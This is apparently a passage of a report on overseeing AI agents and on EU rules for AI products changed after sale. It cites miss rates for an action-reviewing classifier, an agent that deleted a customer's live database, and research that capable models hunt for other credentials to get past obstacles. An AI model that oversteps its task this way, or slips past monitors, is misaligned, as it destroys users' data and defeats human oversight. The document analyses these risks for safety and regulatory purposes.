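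The company has a commercial interest in this conclusion, since agents that wait for approval get less done. Its classifier also does worse in other tests. Resilient Cyber reports that it missed 17% of real cases in which an agent had overstepped its task, and that Anthropic does not consider it a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes systems. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that in an outside test on 128 scenarios, such as cleaning up old files or restarting a service, the classifier missed 115 of 142 risky actions, or 81%. Another Claude model did most of the labelling in that test, and people may disagree about which actions were risky. Even so, the miss rate varies from 11% to 81% between tests, so the classifier's performance is too uncertain for it to be the only protection for a live database.

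Having tired people review what the classifier lets through would not help much either. If the classifier catches 89% and they catch 13.6% of the rest, together they catch 90.5%.

A better answer is to ask people for approval less often. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them before it starts work, which suggests that they read requests that seem worth reading, although some of those rejections are surely about taste. A company could let the agent make reversible changes freely but require a person to type the name of any live database before the agent can delete it. Someone who sees that request twice a year is likely to consider it carefully.

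Grigorev was paying attention, so his accident shows a different weakness. The proposal to "destroy" the duplicates did not indicate that Terraform's list now included the live platform. A useful request would have included the database's name and row count. The software that carries out the command should supply these details, because an agent that has mistaken the target will describe the wrong one.

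### Retesting after a model upgrade

Permissions determine what an agent can do, but how often it attempts those actions depends on the model. A model upgrade, or a change the supplier makes without notice, can therefore change the risk even if the permissions stay the same.

The evidence on whether newer models are safer is mixed. In Khurdi's tests, the weakest model caused damage on 7 of the 20 tasks and the most capable on one. Jha and colleagues argue that more capable models are more creative at getting past obstacles, and therefore more likely to do something unsafe in the process. Both can be true, because a better model makes fewer careless mistakes but also looks for another credential after a mismatch, when an older model might have given up.

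People also give a better model more work and watch it less. Suppose the new model in the earlier example picks the wrong target half as often, and the company responds by giving it four times as many tasks:

2,000 × 1/200 × 1/100 = 0.1 live deletions a year

The risk has doubled, even though the model is more careful.

Before an upgrade, the company should run the old and new models on a copy of its live system, with the same permissions and instructions, and compare the state of the data afterwards. The tests should concentrate on the actions it rated as irreversible:

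- Each task needs many runs. Three hundred without damage would show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1%.
- Some runs should include harmless errors, such as an expired password, an empty table or a missing file.
- Any classifier that reviews commands needs a new test, because the new model may phrase or combine its commands differently.
- Staff should practise a stop and a full restore, in case the new model works faster than they can react.

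Service providers also need such tests, which must cover agents they did not build. When Crane reported the deletion, Railway's chief executive replied, "We have evals for this." Railway continually tests its own agent for regressions, but the agent that deleted the data was the customer's and had called Railway's interface directly.

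## European rules for AI products that change after sale

A company that upgrades the model behind its software agent usually decides how much retesting to do. European Union law limits that choice for AI products that could injure people. Before sale, the product must pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the legal requirements. The maker carries this out alone or with a notified body, an independent testing organisation. If someone later makes a "substantial modification", the product needs a new assessment.

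Two European Union laws define that term differently. The *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) covers AI systems that it classifies as high-risk, such as the AI in many medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, covers factory robots. Both were due to apply to robots with high-risk AI, but in July 2026 *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, exempted machinery from most of the AI Act and postponed the main high-risk rules for other systems.

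### Duties after sale under the AI Act

The AI Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage the system's risks throughout its lifetime. The steps are much the same as in the warehouse robot's assessment cycle. The provider has to repeat them regularly and take account of risks that appear only in data collected during use.

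Article 72 requires the provider to collect that data under a written monitoring plan. The provider must actively gather and analyse information about the system's performance, not just wait for complaints, so that it can tell whether the system still meets the requirements. The original Act required the European Commission, the EU's executive, to set a mandatory template for these plans. The Digital Omnibus made the template voluntary so that providers could fit their monitoring to their own organisation.

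Providers must also report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they happened. An incident is serious if the AI system directly or indirectly causes one of the harms that the Act lists. The deadlines in the EU AI Act's *Article 73* depend on the harm:

| Incident | Latest report after the provider becomes aware |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
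| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

The provider has to report sooner if it establishes early that the system caused or probably caused the incident. If someone has died, it has to report as soon as it suspects that the system was the cause. The provider may send an incomplete report first. Makers of medical devices report injuries under medical device law instead.

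While investigating, the provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause. A company that wants to roll back a faulty update immediately should therefore keep an exact copy of the faulty version.

### When a change is substantial

Article 3 of the AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change after sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first conformity assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter its intended purpose. Article 43 then requires a new assessment, even if the system stays with the same user.

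The word "affect" is open to interpretation. The more sensible reading is that a change affects compliance if the system might no longer meet a requirement. The Act's introductory text supports this reading, since it calls for a new assessment when a change "may affect" compliance and gives a new operating system and a new software architecture as examples. A strict reader could instead treat almost every unplanned retraining as substantial, because accuracy is one of the requirements and any retraining changes it.

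Article 43 also covers systems that keep learning after sale. Changes to these systems do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation, including how the system will continue to comply. The FDA's predetermined change control plans are similar, but the FDA authorises each plan, while many EU providers assess their own systems.

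Under Article 25, a customer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on all the provider's duties. So does a company that sells the system under its own name, or that gives an ordinary AI system a high-risk purpose, for example by using a general chatbot to rank job applicants. The original provider is then no longer responsible for that system, but it must help the new provider. The Digital Omnibus specifies that this help includes documentation, information about known failure modes and access for testing, and it adds fines for refusing. The original provider does not have to help if it has clearly stated that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

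### The narrower test for machinery

The Machinery Regulation also exempts changes that the manufacturer foresaw or planned. Any other change is substantial only if it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk, and the machine then needs extra guards or protective devices that require a change to the existing safety control system, or extra measures to keep it stable and strong.

In the warehouse example, an update triples the rate at which a robot fails to detect people. If retraining can fix the fault, the robot needs no new guard, so the update may not be a substantial modification even though it is dangerous. The manufacturer must still correct, withdraw or recall the robot immediately, because it no longer meets the safety requirements. If the robot puts people at risk, the manufacturer must also inform the national authorities, much as Waymo had to file its recalls in the United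 States.

A factory owner who substantially modifies a machine counts as its manufacturer and has to assess it again. If the machine is part of a linked group, the owner only has to reassess the machines that the change affects. Importers and distributors count as the manufacturer after a smaller change, since it only has to be one that might affect compliance.

### Safety functions with "self-evolving behaviour"

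The Machinery Regulation requires a notified body to assess any safety function that uses machine learning and has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". It does not define the phrase, and Cristal Standards (2025) reports considerable debate about it among AI practitioners and lawyers.

In the Machinery Regulation, "self-evolving" could cover only models that keep learning in use, or every model trained on data, including those frozen before sale. The narrow reading fits the ordinary meaning of the term better, and the regulation's introductory text supports it by excluding software "incapable of learning or evolving", which seems to describe a frozen model. The broad reading better fits the reasons for the rule, because the same text justifies outside assessment partly by these systems' opacity and dependence on data, which frozen models share.

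If the narrow reading is right, a company that builds a frozen person-detection system into its robot can generally assess the robot without a third party. A company that sells such a system separately can avoid third-party assessment only if it follows official standards that cover all the relevant requirements. The robot would probably also fall outside the AI rules planned for machinery in 2028. Those rules will cover only high-risk AI, and a safety component is high-risk only if the product containing it needs a third-party assessment. Whether the manufacturer has to report accidents under the new rules may therefore depend on how one undefined phrase is interpreted.

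### Four changes to a factory robot

A hypothetical manufacturer sells a robot arm that lifts car doors onto an assembly line. A frozen vision model detects people, and the arm slows when someone comes within three metres and stops when they come within one. The manufacturer sells the arm after the Machinery Regulation takes effect, and the instructions limit its use to car plants.

Engineers then find a bug. When two cameras restart together, the software can use an old image for half a second. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 80 centimetres in that time, most of the one-metre margin. The repair makes the arm behave as the manufacturer originally assessed it, so it is not a substantial modification under the Machinery Regulation, and almost certainly would not be one under the AI Act's test. But because of the fault, the manufacturer still has to repair the robots immediately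 and inform the authorities in every EU country where it sold them. The robots must also log the new version of the safety software, and the log has to cover five years. If the repair makes the model miss more people, the manufacturer has to correct the arm again, whether or not the change counts as substantial.

The manufacturer also plans to retrain the model every six months on images from customers' plants. Its risk assessment specifies the cameras, the detection distances and a pass mark of fewer than one miss in 10,000 test scenes. A new model that has no misses in 30,000 scenes meets that mark with 95% confidence. The plan covers only models that pass the test, and neither law would require a new assessment for them because the manufacturer foresaw the change.

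The rules are less clear about how detailed such a plan must be. The AI Act requires a detailed description in the documentation. The Machinery Regulation's definition requires only that the manufacturer foresaw or planned the change, although according to its introductory text, the risk assessment should address foreseen software updates. A manufacturer that had written only "we will improve the model regularly" might claim to have foreseen everything. Authorities should reject that claim, because nobody can assess the risk of an update without knowing what it may change. But if the manufacturer assessed the robot without an outside body, nobody outside the company may have read the plan.

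Next, a customer moves its robot arm to a frozen-food plant, where workers wear white hooded suits and the cold fogs the cameras. The model now fails to detect far more people. But both laws define a substantial modification as a change to the product, and the customer has not altered the robot. Under the AI Act, one could argue that the customer has changed the intended purpose, which includes the conditions of use in the instructions. That argument is not available under the Machinery Regulation, so the move is mainly a matter for workplace safety law.

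The answer is clearer if the customer adapts the arm. Putting up a plain fence does not make the customer the manufacturer, because it does not alter the safety control system. If the customer makes the model less sensitive so that fog stops the arm less often, and then has to wire a laser scanner into the safety controls to protect people, that is a substantial modification. The customer must then assess the arm as if it had built it. A manufacturer that approves the arm for all "industrial premises" to avoid the question of new sites would have to show that the arm is safe in a frozen-food plant too.

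Finally, the manufacturer releases a version that keeps training its model at each site. This is self-evolving behaviour under any interpretation, so a notified body has to assess it. The Machinery Regulation also forbids changes during learning that could lead to a hazardous situation. Suppose an arm learns that a coat stand beside the line is not a person and no longer stops for it. The arm makes fewer needless stops, but it may fail to stop for a worker in a similar coat. The manufacturer could prevent this with a separate laser scanner whose limits the model cannot change. The arm must also stay within its defined task and movement space, keep records of its safety decisions for a year, and allow people to correct it at any time.

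The AI Act's exemption for learning systems is hard to apply to such a model, because the provider cannot predict what it will learn from data nobody has seen. The provider can set limits, such as a maximum miss rate on a fixed test, and restore the original model in any arm that exceeds them. But 500 arms may soon have 500 different models, and the provider would have to run the test on each one.

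### Which rules apply now

In December 2026, manufacturers still have to follow the old Machinery Directive. The Machinery Regulation replaces it on 20 January 2027, with no overlap, according to *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a guide from DGUV, Germany's statutory accident insurers. The printed Regulation gives 14 January as its start date, but IBF Solutions, a machinery safety company, lists an official correction.

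The Digital Omnibus has been in force since 27 July 2026. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank paper, explains that the Commission proposed starting the high-risk rules once standards and guidance were available. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead, so the rules will start even if the standards are not ready.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
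| 2 August 2026 | Articles 43, 72 and 73 of the AI Act, formally |
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses, such as hiring and education, including Articles 9 and 25 |
| 2 August 2028 | The same rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and equivalent requirements for machinery |

Articles 72 and 73 almost certainly do not bind any provider yet. They cover only high-risk systems, and the Digital Omnibus postponed the article that determines which systems are high-risk, although it did not postpone Articles 72 and 73 themselves. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the start of incident reporting because it was published before that amendment.

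A system already on the market when the high-risk rules start is exempt until its design changes significantly. A provider that has sold at least one unit by then can keep selling identical units without complying. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

The Commission has to write requirements for machinery that match the AI Act's, including those on monitoring and incident reports. It does not have to match Article 25 or 43, so the Machinery Regulation's own test for substantial modifications will still apply to robots.

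Much of the guidance is unfinished. Duball reports in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* that the Commission published its draft on classifying high-risk systems on 19 May 2026. In June, according to CERRE, the Commission's AI Office was still developing guidelines on substantial modification and on who is responsible when several companies contribute to a system. Guidance on monitoring plans is due by 2 September 2027, only three months before the first high-risk rules start. The Commission planned to publish its guide to the Machinery Regulation in the last quarter of 2026, but IBF Solutions reports only draft chapters.

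The technical standards are also late, which was one of the main reasons for the postponement. A provider that follows an official standard can presume it meets the requirements the standard covers. Robot makers may rely on the AI Act's standards until there are separate ones for AI in machinery.

### Is the threshold too vague?

TRENDS Research's *The Post-Deployment Monitoring of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) objects that the AI Act does not clearly define "substantial modification" and leaves the provider to decide what counts as one. A provider that wants to avoid a new assessment therefore has a reason to call its change minor.

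A single numerical threshold would be worse, however, because a one-point fall in accuracy may hardly matter in one system but be deadly in a robot that has to stop for people. Providers can also remove much of the doubt by planning their changes and setting pass marks. Their judgement is not final, since authorities can examine their documentation and fine them.

These replies justify a flexible definition but not the lack of guidance. The FDA has published examples of changes that fall inside and outside a plan, and the Commission could do the same. The food plant would be a good example to include because the wording of the law gives no clear answer in that case.

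### Could the rules delay safety updates?

Companies may put off improvements if each one could require a new assessment. This objection is weak for repairs, because a provider or manufacturer that knows its product breaches the requirements must correct it immediately. It is stronger for improvements the law does not require, such as a new model that better detects crouching workers. It is strongest for older AI systems, which are exempt from the high-risk rules only while their design stays much the same, so their providers could lose the exemption by making them safer.

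Suppose an update would probably halve the warehouse fleet's 7.3 injuries a year but might triple them instead. If the assessment takes six months, delaying a good update allows 1.8 injuries that it would have prevented. Releasing a bad update without an assessment causes 7.3 additional injuries if nobody notices the problem for six months. Even if the assessment catches every bad update, waiting prevents injuries on balance only if more than one in five updates is bad. If the assessment takes two weeks, that threshold falls to about one in 50.

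Requiring reassessment can therefore improve safety if assessments are quick, but slow assessments may do harm. This is also a good reason to exempt planned changes from this requirement, since the company does much of the assessment work before the update exists.

### What if nobody notices the harm?

The deadlines for reporting an incident start only when somebody becomes aware of it. TRENDS Research point out that the reporting system depends on providers being able to detect incidents and willing to report them. They cite a 2025 survey in which fewer than half of organisations, and 9% of small companies, monitored their AI systems in use for accuracy, drift and misuse.

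The AI Act partly addresses this objection. Article 72 requires providers to look for problems, and deployers must tell them about serious incidents. People at a factory will also notice when a robot hits someone, although they may blame the worker and never ask whether the model failed. Harm is harder to notice when software misses an illness, as the sepsis model did.

The reporting of near misses is a larger gap. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes incident reports as an early warning system, but a robot arm that stops a centimetre from a worker's head has caused no serious incident, so the provider need not report it. A good monitoring plan would count such events. A robot that keeps learning will have to record its safety decisions, but the Machinery Regulation requires those records only so that authorities can check compliance on request. It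 does not require anyone to search them for near misses.
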